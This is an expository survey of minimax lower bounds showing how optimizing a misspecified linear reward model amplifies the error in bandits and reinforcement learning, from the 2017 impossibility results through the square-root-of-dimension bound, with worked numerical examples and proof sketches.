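# Lower bounds on how much optimization amplifies reward misspecification error

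## The problem: optimizing a reward that the model can only approximate

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of learning by trial and error. A learner has k actions to choose from and does not know their mean rewards. In each round it picks one action and sees only that action's reward, which is the action's mean plus random noise. The name comes from a gambler at a row of slot machines, who has to play the machines to work out which one pays best.

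A learner can try every action when there are ten, but with ten million it has to use what it learns about some actions to predict the rewards of others. The usual approach is to describe each action a by a feature vector φ(a), a list of d numbers, and to use a linear model that predicts the reward as a weighted sum of these features, ⟨φ(a), θ⟩. The weights θ are unknown, but there are only d of them. If the model were exactly right and there were no noise, trying d well-chosen actions would be enough to determine θ, and therefore the reward of every action.

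Real rewards are rarely an exact weighted sum of anyone's features. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, write the true mean reward as

μ(a) = ⟨φ(a), θ⟩ + Δ(a), with |Δ(a)| ≤ ε for every action a.

Let θ be the weights that minimize the largest gap. That smallest possible value is the misspecification error ε, and when ε = 0 the model class is realizable. The learner is given the features and, in some versions, ε, but no other information about the leftovers Δ(a). Each of the k leftovers can be anywhere between −ε and ε, and they need not be smooth or random. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) describes this uniform notion of misspecification as the most studied one. Other work makes the weaker assumption that an expected squared gap or an average gap is bounded.

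### Regret, and two kinds of error

Regret measures what the learner loses by not knowing the best action. If μ* is the best mean reward and X(t) is the action in round t, the cumulative regret over n rounds is the expected sum of μ* − μ(X(t)). Simple regret is the same gap for one final choice. A learner that settles on an action 3ε worse than the best has simple regret 3ε, and playing that action for n rounds adds 3εn to its cumulative regret.

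Theorems in this area usually omit constant factors. O(ε√d) means at most some fixed multiple of ε√d, Ω(ε√d) means at least some fixed multiple of it, and Θ(ε√d) means both. A tilde over the letter means the bound also omits logarithmic factors.

Maran and Szepesvári (2026) note in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* that a contribution of nε to cumulative regret over n rounds is in general unavoidable. In an extreme case, every feature is zero, so the model predicts zero reward for every action, but one action has reward ε and all the others have reward −ε. If there are far more actions than rounds, the learner will probably never find the good action, and it loses 2ε in nearly every round. Since some loss proportional to ε is unavoidable, the theory concerns the factor that multiplies ε, called the amplification factor.

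The misspecification error ε matters because more data does not remove it. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2011), in *Random design analysis of ridge regression*, split each observation into a linear prediction, an approximation term and a noise term. For a given action a, the approximation term Δ(a) is fixed and the noise is random, so averaging repeated measurements reduces the noise but leaves Δ(a) unchanged. In their bound for least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the data, noise contributes a squared estimation error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the noise variance, d the number of features and n the number of observations. With ten features and a variance of 1, that is 0.01 after 1,000 observations and 0.0001 after 100,000. A misspecification error of ε = 0.1, by contrast, has a square of 0.01 regardless of n.

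### The benchmark: a loss of 2ε

Suppose someone hands the learner the best weights θ, and it picks the action â with the highest predicted reward. Let a* be the action that is truly best. Then

μ(â) ≥ ⟨φ(â), θ⟩ − ε ≥ ⟨φ(a*), θ⟩ − ε ≥ μ(a*) − 2ε.

The outer steps hold because predictions are never off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because â has the highest prediction. So the learner loses at most 2ε, whatever the number of actions or features. For example, if two actions have identical features and true rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, the best prediction for both is 0.5, so ε is 0.1. A learner that breaks the tie by choosing the worse action loses 0.2, the full 2ε.

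The argument holds regardless of where the weights came from. If an estimate is within δ of the true reward at every action, the action with the highest estimated reward has a true reward within 2δ of the best. Lattimore and colleagues use this step to derive optimization guarantees from estimation guarantees. A learner that could use data to reduce its maximum error to a few times ε would therefore match the benchmark up to a constant factor.

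In practice, the learner doesn't know θ and has to estimate it from rewards that include the model's approximation error. A learner with time to try all k actions can ignore the model and do better than 2ε, so whether it can achieve 2ε is only in question when k is too large for that. For linear bandits with d features, the factor of 2 becomes a factor of order √d in the worst case, where √d is about 32 for a thousand features.

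### Why supervised learning gives hope

In ordinary supervised learning, the dimension does not amplify misspecification error. Suppose we draw n actions at random from some distribution, observe their rewards, fit θ by least squares, and test the fit on fresh actions from the same distribution. Under reasonable boundedness conditions, Lattimore and colleagues give the average squared error as O(d/n + ε²). The dimension d appears only in the term that shrinks with more data, and ε² is multiplied only by a constant.

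This holds because least squares, given unlimited data, finds the weights with the smallest average squared error over the distribution. The best uniform weights θ have a squared error of at most ε² at every action, and hence on average, so the least-squares weights also have an average squared error of at most ε². For finite samples, Hsu and colleagues show that the multiplier on the squared approximation error is 1 plus a term of order d/n when no single feature vector is far out of proportion to the rest, so it tends to 1 as data accumulate. *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* (2011) gives a bound of the same form for noisy data. The bound multiplies the best achievable squared error by 1 plus a small term and adds 8σ²m/n for the noise, where m is the dimension.

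Prediction can therefore still work well when the model class is good but imperfect. One might expect the same of optimization, since the learner could fit the rewards by least squares and choose the action with the highest predicted reward.

### One action instead of an average

An optimizer receives the reward of the one action it selects, not the average. It selects that action because the action's estimated reward is high, and overestimation can be what makes it high.

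A small made-up example shows the whole effect. It has 1,000 actions and a single feature. For 999 ordinary actions, the feature is 0.1 and the true reward is 0.05. For one outlier, the feature is 1 and the true reward is −0.6. The weight with the smallest worst-case error is θ = −0.5, which predicts −0.05 for the ordinary actions and −0.5 for the outlier. Its error is exactly 0.1 on every action, so ε = 0.1. A learner using this weight picks an ordinary action and loses no reward.

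With unlimited noise-free data spread evenly over the 1,000 actions, least squares gives a weight of about 0.4, because the ordinary actions dominate the fit. That weight predicts 0.04 for the ordinary actions, which is nearly right, and 0.4 for the outlier, which is wrong by 1.0. The average squared error is about 0.0011, far below ε² = 0.01, so the fit is excellent by the standards of supervised learning. But the learner picks the outlier, because its predicted reward is highest, and loses 0.65, which is 6.5 times ε and more than three times the benchmark.

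More data of the same kind would not help here, but different data would. If the learner samples only the outlier, it fits θ = −0.6, predicts −0.06 for the ordinary actions, has a maximum error of 0.11, and chooses correctly. A bandit learner can do this because it decides which actions to try, but it does not know in advance where accuracy will matter. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) interpret their hardness results this way in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* They study reinforcement learning, where actions also change the situation the learner faces next, and they point out that their assumptions would permit efficient learning if the data distribution were fixed. The difficulty is that the learner does not know which distribution to minimize its error on.

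Sampling the outlier fixes the problem when there is only one feature. It is much less obvious that a few well-chosen samples can limit the error on every action at once when there are hundreds of features and millions of actions pointing in different directions.

### Maximum error against average error

If the squared error is averaged evenly over k actions, an error of e at one action adds only e²/k to the average. A root-mean-square error of ε therefore allows an error of ε√k at one action, which is 1,000ε when there are a million actions. Unless more is known about the model class, a bound on the average error barely limits the error at the action an optimizer chooses.

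A linear model does limit how errors can accumulate, to a degree that depends on its features. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvari, 2025) identifies the governing quantity as the Lebesgue constant Λ, a number from approximation theory. Λ is the largest absolute value the least-squares fit can reach anywhere when the target function never exceeds 1 in absolute value. With unlimited data, the maximum error of least squares is at most (1 + Λ)ε, and for any features and sampling distribution, some targets bring it arbitrarily close to (Λ − 1)ε or above it. In the example above, Λ is about 9.2, so the upper bound is 1.02, and the actual error is 1.00.

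The values differ enormously between familiar kinds of features. *Beyond Least Squares* lists several, with d features in each case:

| Features | Sampling distribution | Lebesgue constant |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of the cells of a partition | any | 1 |
| Wavelets or continuous B-splines on an interval | uniform | bounded, whatever d is |
| Fourier series on an interval | uniform | O(log d) |
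| Polynomials on an interval | uniform | Θ(d) |

Optimization amplifies the error only slightly when the reward is fitted with localized features, but can amplify it greatly with high-degree polynomials. Adding features can lower ε and never raises it, but in the bad cases it can raise the multiplier faster than it lowers ε. Maran and Szepesvári point out that the extra complexity can then hurt even with infinite data, where overfitting plays no part.

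The same distinction applies to what a theorem assumes. The uniform ε is a strong assumption, since it requires the model to be reasonably accurate at every action, including ones nobody would ever choose. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) explains that this assumption guarantees the class contains at least one predictor that stays accurate when the test points come from somewhere other than the training data. A bound on the average gap does not guarantee this, because the class might contain only one predictor, with all its errors on the points that matter later, and a learner that must output a member of the class could not avoid them. Lower bounds proved under the uniform assumption are therefore more striking, because a good predictor exists and the learner still fails to find it.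 Coverage describes how well the data represent the chosen action, and it becomes central once the learner can no longer collect its own data.

### How to read a minimax lower bound

Most negative results on this subject are minimax statements. Lattimore and colleagues define theirs through query complexity, in a bandit without noise. A learner must name an action within δ of the best for every reward vector the assumptions allow. Its worst-case count is the expected number of actions it queries on the reward vector that requires the most queries. The query complexity is the smallest worst-case count among all such learners. A lower bound on it means that every such learner needs at least that many queries, on average, on some instance.

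A lower bound of this kind means that every algorithm has a bad instance, which may differ from one algorithm to the next. No single instance is bad for all algorithms, because for any fixed reward vector, some algorithm always names its best action, though that algorithm fails on nearly every other instance. Similarly, if a prize is behind one of 100 doors, each door is easy for someone who happens to start there, but for any search strategy, randomized or not, there is a door that takes at least 50.5 openings on average to reach. A positive result gives one algorithm a guarantee that holds on every instance. When the lower bound and the guarantee match up to constants, improving the worst case by more than a constant factor requires stronger assumptions about the problem.

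Many of these bounds are also worst-case over the features. They show that some feature matrix (the table whose rows are the feature vectors) is hard, but many others are easy. Lattimore and colleagues acknowledge that their result has "a worst-case flavour" and give the matrix of all zeros as a counterexample. With zero features and uniform error ε, all rewards lie within 2ε of each other, so any action meets the benchmark without any queries.

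In Du and colleagues' construction, almost all feature extractors give a hard instance, because the construction uses feature vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, as random directions in a high-dimensional space typically are. But only the features are random. The reward is a special one, with a single success among a vast number of failures, and Du and colleagues suggest that further assumptions, for instance on the distribution of rewards, could be crucial. The features people use in practice aren't random directions either, as the spread of Lebesgue constants from 1 to order d shows. A minimax bound limits what an algorithm can guarantee when it knows only d and ε. It doesn't determine how much a particular algorithm will lose on a particular reward, which could be nothing at all.

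## 2017 to October 2019: the first impossibility results

The earliest of these lower bounds concerns large errors. In *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) studied algorithms that do as well as possible when rewards are perfectly linear, with regret over T rounds of order d√T up to logarithmic factors. They proved that for every such algorithm there is a linear bandit with the wrong reward on a single arm (action) where regret grows in proportion to T. The average loss per round then does not shrink towards zero, as it would with regret of order d√T.

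### One neglected arm

The proof starts from a perfectly linear bandit with one good arm and c√T poor arms, where c is a constant. The good arm's reward is nearly 1 higher than any other arm's, so the regret is roughly the number of times the learner plays a poor arm. The regret is by assumption at most αd√T for some constant α, so at least one poor arm gets at most αd/c plays on average, however large T is. For example, with d = 5, α = c = 1 and a million rounds, the 1,000 poor arms get at most 5,000 plays in total, so at least one gets no more than five on average.

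Ghosh and colleagues then raise the mean reward of that arm until it is the best one. The learner can detect the change only by playing the arm, and a few noisy rewards are weak evidence. The change lowers the probability of any history in which the learner rarely plays this arm by at most a factor that does not depend on T. So with some fixed probability the learner still plays the previously best arm in all but about d√T rounds, and each of those plays now adds to its regret. It could avoid this by playing every poor arm regularly, but then it would no longer achieve regret d√T on the linear instance.

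This leaves open the case where every deviation is small. The neglected arm overtakes the good one only if its reward rises by more than the gap between them, which is nearly 1 when all the original rewards lie between 0 and 1. If no reward deviates by more than 0.05, no poor arm can become the best and the argument fails. Narrowing the gap doesn't help much, because the loss per round is the change minus the gap, so it is always smaller than the change. The theorem therefore proves a lasting loss, but not one many times larger than the error.

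OFUL is an algorithm that keeps a set of plausible weights and plays the arm with the highest reward under any of them. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that OFUL keeps its d√T regret if the deviations are small enough. But Lattimore and colleagues point out that the condition involves the square root of the summed squared deviations, which can be as large as ε√k for k arms. With a million arms and ε = 0.01, that is 10. The result therefore didn't cover large action sets, where a learner most needs a linear model.

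Ghosh and colleagues also proposed a remedy for large errors that affect most arms. Their algorithm first plays d + 1 arms k times each. It fits the weights to d of them, predicts the reward of the last one, and compares the prediction with the observed average. If the two agree within their margins of error, it continues with OFUL. Otherwise it ignores the features and switches to UCB, a standard bandit algorithm with regret of order √(NT) for N arms and T rounds. The test will usually miss a single arm among thousands that does not fit the linear model, so the remedy does not contradict the lower bound. The switch to UCB also helps only when there are far more rounds than arms, since √(NT) is no better than T when N is about T.

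The algorithm was tested on search-ranking data from Yahoo, grouped into 500 arms with 50 features. A linear fit was off by 0.15 on average and by 0.67 at worst, against a mean reward of 1.13. With k = 70, the algorithm correctly switched to UCB, but only after 3,570 rounds of testing that added to its regret. With k = 10, it wrongly stayed with OFUL and had high regret.

### A tree with one rewarding leaf

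In October 2019, Du and colleagues proved a lower bound for errors that are small everywhere. They work in reinforcement learning, where each action also moves the agent to a new state. A policy π is a rule for choosing the action in each state, and a trajectory is one run from start to finish. The value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following π.

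The features φ(s, a) must now predict these values instead of immediate rewards. Du and colleagues assume that for every policy and step, some weights on the features predict the values of all states and actions to within δ. This δ is the misspecification error for values, as ε is for rewards. The assumption is stronger than one that covers only the best policy's values, so a lower bound that holds under it is more surprising.

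The environment is a full binary tree with H levels and no randomness. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each step until it reaches one of the 2^(H−1) leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. A policy whose expected reward is within 1/2 of the best possible has to reach the rewarding leaf at least half the time.

Without features, a learner can find that leaf only by trying the 2^(H−1) leaves one at a time, and choosing at random doesn't help. Du and colleagues prove this with Yao's minimax principle, which lets them put the reward at a random leaf and consider only deterministic algorithms. Such an algorithm receives only zero rewards until it succeeds, so the order in which it visits the leaves does not depend on where the reward is. If it visits fewer than 90% of them, it fails more than 10% of the time. A learner that succeeds with probability 0.9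 therefore needs about 0.9 × 2^(H−1) trajectories in the worst case, or about 944,000 for a tree with 21 levels.

### Exponentially many nearly perpendicular vectors

Du and colleagues use a fact about high-dimensional space to show that good features need not shorten the search. In m dimensions, at most m nonzero vectors can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. For any n > 2, there are n vectors of length 1 whose pairwise inner products all lie between −δ and δ, as long as m is at least 8 ln n/δ². Equivalently, m dimensions can hold about exp(mδ²/8) such vectors, which is about 268,000 when m = 10,000 and δ = 0.1.

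The proof draws the vectors at random. For any pair, we can rotate the space so that one vector points along the first axis, which makes the inner product equal to the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so a typical square is about 1/m. The probability that the square of the first coordinate exceeds β/m is at most exp(−β/4) when β is at least 6. Setting β = 8 ln n makes this probability at most 1/n² and makes β/m at most δ². There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair fails is below 1/2, and at least half of all random draws have the required property.

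### Features that fit every policy

Du and colleagues give each state s in the tree one of these vectors, p(s), which has d/2 coordinates. The features for one action are p(s) followed by d/2 zeros, and the features for the other are d/2 zeros followed by p(s).

At each level above the leaves, only one state lies on the path to the rewarding leaf, and only one action there stays on the path. Every other choice has value 0 under every policy, because the reward is then out of reach. The choice on the path has some value q between 0 and 1, which is the probability that π follows the rest of the path. For the weights θ, take q times the features of that choice. The predictions are then as follows:

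- For the choice on the path, the prediction is q, which is exactly right.
- For the same action in any other state, the true value is 0 and the prediction is q times a small inner product, so it is off by at most δ.
- For the other action, the features and the weights have no nonzero coordinates in common, so the prediction is 0, which is exactly right.

Whichever leaf holds the reward, good weights therefore exist. An agent with the weights for the best policy would predict 1 for the right move and 0 for the wrong one at every step down to the leaf, and would lose no reward. But those weights are the features of the choices on the path, so finding them amounts to finding the leaf. The features are the same wherever the rewarding leaf is, so they don't help the agent locate it.

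Failed trajectories don't help much either. If the model were exact, each observed 0 would restrict θ to weights that predict exactly 0 there, and d independent restrictions would determine θ. When the model may be off by up to δ, observing 0 at one leaf doesn't rule out the weights for any other leaf.

Nearly perpendicular features also supply what was missing from the 2017 argument. A reward of 1 at a single leaf is far from the prediction of a model that outputs 0 everywhere, but with these features, other weights can fit that reward exactly while keeping the error at the other leaves to at most δ.

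### The size of the bound

The tree needs about 2^H vectors in d/2 dimensions, so it fits if 2^H is at most about exp(dδ²/16). It also needs 2^H − 1 states. If the environment is too small or the features too few, the same construction works with a shallower tree. The theorem is that any algorithm that finds a policy within 1/2 of the best with probability 0.9 needs a number of trajectories of order

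min(|S|, 2^H, exp(dδ²/16)),

where |S| is the number of states. The exponential term is extremely sensitive to both d and δ:

| Features (d) | Error (δ) | exp(dδ²/16) | Deepest tree that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.1 | about 13 | 3 levels |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | about 28,000 | 14 levels |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 500 | 9 levels |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10^27 | 90 levels |

For δ = 0.1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 features raises the exponent from 6.25 to 62.5. But the smallest of the three terms determines the bound. The term 2^H is the smallest when the horizon is shorter than about dδ²/11. With 100,000 features and a horizon of 20, the bound is of order a million, and adding features does not raise it. The number of states is the smallest term only when the environment is too small to hold the tree, which in the 10,000-feature case means fewer than about 500 states.

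The 10,000-feature case is not very impressive. A tree with 9 levels has 511 states with two actions each, so 10,000 features are enough to give every state-action pair its own coordinate and represent all values exactly. At δ = 0.1, state-action pairs outnumber features only above roughly 14,000 dimensions. Beyond that point, the features do compress the problem, and the number of trajectories soon becomes extremely large.

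The same formula gives an amplification factor. For a tree with H levels, the smallest error δ the construction allows is about 3.3√(H/d), so a loss of 1/2 is about 0.15√(d/H) times δ. For a fixed horizon H, this factor grows with the square root of the dimension d, as it does in the bandit version that Lattimore and colleagues published a month later.

### Why knowing the environment does not help

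Reinforcement learning is often hard because the agent doesn't know how to reach the states that matter. Du and colleagues remove this difficulty by letting the learner know every transition and jump to any state. All the instances share the same tree and features, so the only thing the learner doesn't know is which leaf has the reward. Querying a leaf still reveals only whether that leaf has the reward.

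The tree also gives the same lower bound when the features predict the transition probabilities and rewards instead of the values, with an error of at most δ in each entry. This condition still allows a large total error, because small errors in the probabilities of exponentially many next states can add up. Du and colleagues note that efficient algorithms exist when the total error over next states is small.

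Features can also describe the best policy directly. In the tree, one feature is enough, with value +1 for one action and −1 for the other. At each level, a weight of +1 or −1 picks the right action for the state on the path, and in every other state both actions are equally good. The features can therefore represent an optimal policy exactly, but finding it still takes about 2^H trajectories. In a more elaborate version, every state has a unique best action and the linear rule separates it from the alternative by a clear margin, but the number of trajectories is still exponential in the smaller of H and d. An agent that can watch an expert needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations to learn the rule.

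### Perfect and nearly perfect features

Six years earlier, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization* (Wen and Van Roy, 2013) had shown that an agent can learn quickly when its features represent the optimal values exactly and the environment is deterministic. The algorithm keeps every value function consistent with its observations and acts on the most optimistic one. For linear functions, the number of episodes with suboptimal actions grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Du and colleagues compare this result with their own theorem and conclude that a perfect representation can be exponentially better than a good but imperfect one.

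In the tree, features that represent the values exactly for every possible position of the reward need at least 2^(H−1) dimensions, one for each leaf. With 21 levels, this is more than a million, so an algorithm whose number of trajectories grows with the dimension does no better than trying every leaf. For this family of problems, allowing an error of 0.1 reduces the dimension to about 23,000, but the learner still needs about 944,000 trajectories, nearly as many as there are leaves.

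*Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2020) showed that in environments without randomness, the change comes at a threshold above zero error. Let d be the number of features and ρ the smallest difference in value between a best action and one that is not best. If the error is below a constant times ρ/√d, up to logarithmic factors, an agent can still find the optimal policy with a number of trajectories roughly proportional to d. If the error is much larger, some instances take more than polynomially many. In the tree, ρ is 1, so the threshold for 10,000 features is of order 0.01.

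Du and colleagues left open whether perfect features for the optimal values are enough when the environment is random. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proved they are not. Any reliable planner may need a number of queries exponential in either d or H, even with a simulator it can start from any state. The paper's instances have exponentially many actions, but the only randomness is in the rewards at the last step. There, the best action's advantage is exponentially small, so the noise hides it.

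A natural response is to require a substantial gap between the best action and the next best. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) showed that polynomially many queries are then enough with a simulator, but an agent that has to start each trajectory from the beginning can still need exponentially many. In their construction, every move has at least an even chance of ending in a state where there is nothing left to learn, so the agent almost never gets deep enough to see informative rewards.

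So when the features represent only the optimal values, the contrast between perfect and nearly perfect features depends on the environment having no randomness. When they represent the values of every policy, the contrast also holds in random environments. Du and colleagues prove in an appendix that a learner with a simulator then needs only polynomially many trajectories if the features are exact. At each level, the learner picks d state-action pairs such that the features of every other pair are a linear combination of theirs, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Working backwards from the last level, it estimates the values of those d pairs by simulation and extends the estimates to all the others. If the features have an error of order √(H/d), the tree is a counterexample to any such guarantee.

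### How typical is the hard instance?

Du and colleagues describe their lower bounds as "not pathological in nature" and suggest that the same difficulties may arise in practice. Their evidence is that almost any random features make the tree hard, so the result does not depend on a delicate arrangement of vectors. But the features people use are not random, and in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, Van Roy and Dong (2019) observe that the tree's features carry no useful information about the reward.

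The difficulty depends at least as much on the reward as on the features. Finding the rewarded leaf would take just as long without any features, so the features only fail to remove a difficulty that already exists. Guessing a password is similar, because a wrong guess does not reveal how close it was. If partial progress earned partial reward, or if neighbouring leaves had similar rewards, the learner could get information about many leaves from one trajectory and the proof would fail.

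Du and colleagues also argue that the features often come from the last layer of a neural network, and that modern networks are large enough for d to be much greater than H. But the bound requires d to be about 11H/δ², which is about 1,100 features for each level of the tree at δ = 0.1 and about 110,000 at δ = 0.01. For a last layer with 4,096 features, the exponential term is about 13 at δ = 0.1, which is too small to matter, and about 28,000 at δ = 0.2. Whether the theorem matters for such a network therefore depends on a modest difference in δ, and δ is very hard to measure because it is the largest error over every state, action and policy.

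## November 2019: the square-root-of-dimension lower bound for linear bandits

In Du and colleagues' tree, the only difficulty is choosing among the leaves. Lattimore and colleagues kept only the leaves, which gives an ordinary bandit with k actions and no states. They also let the size of the reward vary, so their result gives the number of queries needed for any tolerated loss, expressed as a multiple of ε, while the tree result gives only the number of attempts needed to avoid a loss of 1/2. With d features, a learner may have to search a large share of the actions or accept a loss of order √d times ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

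### One paying action

Suppose one action has reward 1, the other k − 1 actions have reward 0, and there is no noise. The learner knows all of this except which action has reward 1. It must name an action whose reward is less than 1 below the best, and only the action with reward 1 qualifies.

As with the tree, it is enough to let the paying action be equally likely to be any of the k and to consider a learner that tries the actions in a fixed order. The average place of the paying action in that order is

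(1 + 2 + … + k)/k = (k + 1)/2.

So for any learner, randomized or not, at least one choice of the paying action costs that many queries on average. Trying the actions in random order takes (k + 1)/2 queries on average whichever action pays, so this is also the best a learner can do. (Strictly, k − 1 zeros already reveal the paying action. The learner can skip the last query and save 1/k of a query on average, which Lattimore and colleagues' count ignores.)

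The count is for a learner that is never wrong, but allowing mistakes doesn't reduce it much. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) relies on a bound of order (1 − η)k queries for a learner that may fail with probability η, so a learner that may be wrong one time in ten still has to search most of the actions in the worst case.

### Features that fit every possibility

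Each action now gets one of the nearly perpendicular unit vectors that Du and colleagues used, any two of which have an inner product between −γ and γ. For k such vectors, 8 log(k)/γ² dimensions are enough, where log is the natural logarithm.

As in the tree, the weights θ are the feature vector of the rewarded action. The prediction for that action is then exactly 1, and the prediction for any other action, whose true reward is 0, is between −γ and γ. So whichever action is rewarded, a linear function fits all k rewards to within γ.

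A learner that knows only the features and the size of the error must therefore handle all k possibilities. It may also have to handle many other reward vectors, but these can't make its task easier, so the bound of (k + 1)/2 queries still holds.

The features are the same in all k cases, so the learner can't use them to tell which action has the nonzero reward, and each 0 it observes rules out only one action.

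The construction also works with sparse features. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* builds nearly perpendicular vectors with only s nonzero coordinates each, and the learner's search is still exponential in s.

### How the search grows as the tolerated loss shrinks

So far the rewarded action has had a reward of 1. If we instead set its reward to δ and multiply the weights by δ, its prediction is exactly δ and the other predictions are off by at most δγ. A misspecification error of ε therefore allows inner products as large as γ = ε/δ.

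A large δ therefore requires vectors that are very close to perpendicular, and a space of d dimensions has room for fewer of those. It can hold about exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²) of them. Since the search takes about half as many queries as there are actions, this gives Lattimore and colleagues' Corollary 3.3. For any δ > ε, there are features for which finding an action less than δ below the best can take at least

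½ · exp( (d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

queries on average. With 1,000 features, the values are:

| Tolerated loss (δ) | Lower bound on queries |
|---|---|
| 2ε | about 2 × 10^13 |
| 3ε | about 530,000 |
| 4ε | about 1,200 |
| 5ε | about 74 |
| 10ε | about 2 |
| √d·ε, or about 32ε | less than 1 |

To meet the 2ε benchmark in the first row, a learner that has to discover the weights may need about 18 trillion queries. In the last row, the exponent is about 1/8 regardless of the dimension, so the bound is less than one query and poses no obstacle.

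The rows from 5ε down don't show any effect of misspecification. The construction has about twice as many actions as the query bound, so at 5ε it has only about 148. As in Du and colleagues' smaller trees, 1,000 features are then enough to fit any rewards exactly. Even with ε = 0, the learner still needs about 74 queries to find the rewarded action, because of ordinary estimation error from having too few observations.

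The model's error matters only if there are more actions than features. With 1,000 features, the construction has more than 1,000 actions only while δ is below about 4.25ε, so it proves an amplification factor of about 4, whereas the square root of 1,000 is about 32. The factor grows roughly as the square root of d, but the constants and the logarithm make it much smaller than that at moderate dimensions.

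### From queries to regret

A bandit learner also loses reward while it searches. Lattimore and colleagues' Theorem F.1 turns the query bound into a bound on cumulative regret. For some set of features, every algorithm has a reward vector, linear to within ε, on which its regret over n rounds is at least

ε · √( (d − 1)/(8 log k) ) · min(n, (k − 1)/2).

The proof uses the same instance, but starts from the number of actions and works out how large the paying reward can be. With k vectors in d dimensions, the inner products can be as small as γ = √(8 log k/(d − 1)). The predictions for the actions that don't pay are off by at most δγ, and this must not exceed ε. The largest reward allowed is therefore

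δ = ε/γ = ε · √( (d − 1)/(8 log k) ).

The printed proof leaves out the factor ε here and sets δ to the square root alone. The predictions could then be off by as much as 1, and the rewards would not be within ε of a linear function. Restoring ε fixes the step and gives the factor in the theorem.

The learner incurs regret δ in every round before it first plays the rewarding action, so its total regret is at least δ times the expected number of those rounds. In those rounds, every action it plays has mean reward 0, and any noise has the same distribution whichever action is the rewarding one. Its choices therefore can't depend on which action that is.

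Again let the paying action be equally likely to be any of the k. The best the learner can do is to try a new action in every round, and after t rounds it has still missed the paying action with probability 1 − t/k. Adding these probabilities over n rounds gives the expected number of losing rounds,

n · (1 − (n + 1)/(2k)) for n up to k.

At n = k this is (k − 1)/2, and it stops growing there because the learner has tried everything. This is an average over the k cases, so at least one case is as bad as the average.

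For shorter horizons, the printed proof slightly overstates the expected number of losing rounds. It gives a lower bound of min(n, (k − 1)/2), but when n is half of k, the correct value is about three quarters of that. This is roughly the worst ratio at any horizon, so the argument proves the theorem up to a small constant.

### An example with a million actions

With k = 1,000,000 actions, d = 11,053 features and ε = 0.001, 8 log k is about 110.5. The inner products are then at most 0.1, and the amplification factor is √(11,052/110.5), or about 10. One action has reward 0.01 and the others have reward 0.

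With good weights, the prediction is 0.01 for the rewarding action and at most 0.001 for any other, so the right choice is obvious. Without them, the learner loses 0.01 in every round until it tries the rewarding action, which takes about half a million tries on average. The benchmark is a loss of only 0.002 per round. The next table compares the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee on these instances with the regret from losing 2ε in every round.

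| Rounds | Smallest guaranteed regret | Regret at 2ε per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 100 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 950 | 200 |
| 500,000 | 3,750 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,500,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the linear model were exact, 11,053 well-chosen, noiseless queries would determine all million rewards. With an error of 0.001, the learner needs about 500,000 queries unless it accepts a loss of ten times the error.

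A model that predicts 0 for every action has a root-mean-square error of 0.00001, a hundredth of ε, but its maximum error is 0.01. Using the features reduces the best achievable maximum error from 0.01 to 0.001 but doesn't shorten the search.

The losses in this example look small only because of the units. If we multiply all the rewards by 100, the best action has reward 1 and ε is 0.1. The factor of 10 stays the same because it depends only on d and k.

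Noise would make the search much longer than the theorem's lower bound. If each reward had noise of standard deviation 1, one play would give almost no information about whether an action's mean is 0 or 0.01. The learner would need on the order of 10,000 plays of an action to tell which, and on the order of ten billion rounds to search all the actions. The bound includes only the rounds before the first play of the paying action, so it understates the loss when rewards are noisy.

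### Later versions of the bound

Two later papers restate the argument with an explicit reward scale and place the factor ε correctly. In *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020) describe their version as a slight generalization of Du and colleagues' result. The original argument shows that errors of at least about 1/√d make a constant loss unavoidable. The rescaled version also covers smaller errors, for which the unavoidable loss is smaller.

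The proof uses 2K − 1 actions for K rounds, so the learner can try only about half of them. This gives a lower bound of order ε√d·K on regret. The stated bound omits a logarithmic factor, since the positive reward in the proof contains the factor 1/√(8 log(2K − 1)).

Zanette and colleagues then extend the bound to reinforcement learning with H steps. In every other episode, the agent passes through a chain of states, and in each state after the first it must search separately for a rewarding action. Whatever it does, it moves on to the next state, so nothing it learns in one state helps it in another. The loss at each step is of order √d times the inherent Bellman error, where d is the number of features at that step, and the losses add up along the chain. The inherent Bellman error measures how badly a linear function can fail to represent the immediate reward plus the next state's value,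 when that value is itself linear. With a single step, it equals ε.

In *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits*, Chan, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) allow feature vectors of any length L and let P machines choose actions simultaneously in each of T rounds. A single learner can imitate the P machines by taking their actions in sequence and ignoring the results until the end of each batch. The machines therefore can't do better than one learner with TP rounds, so the lower bound applies to them too.

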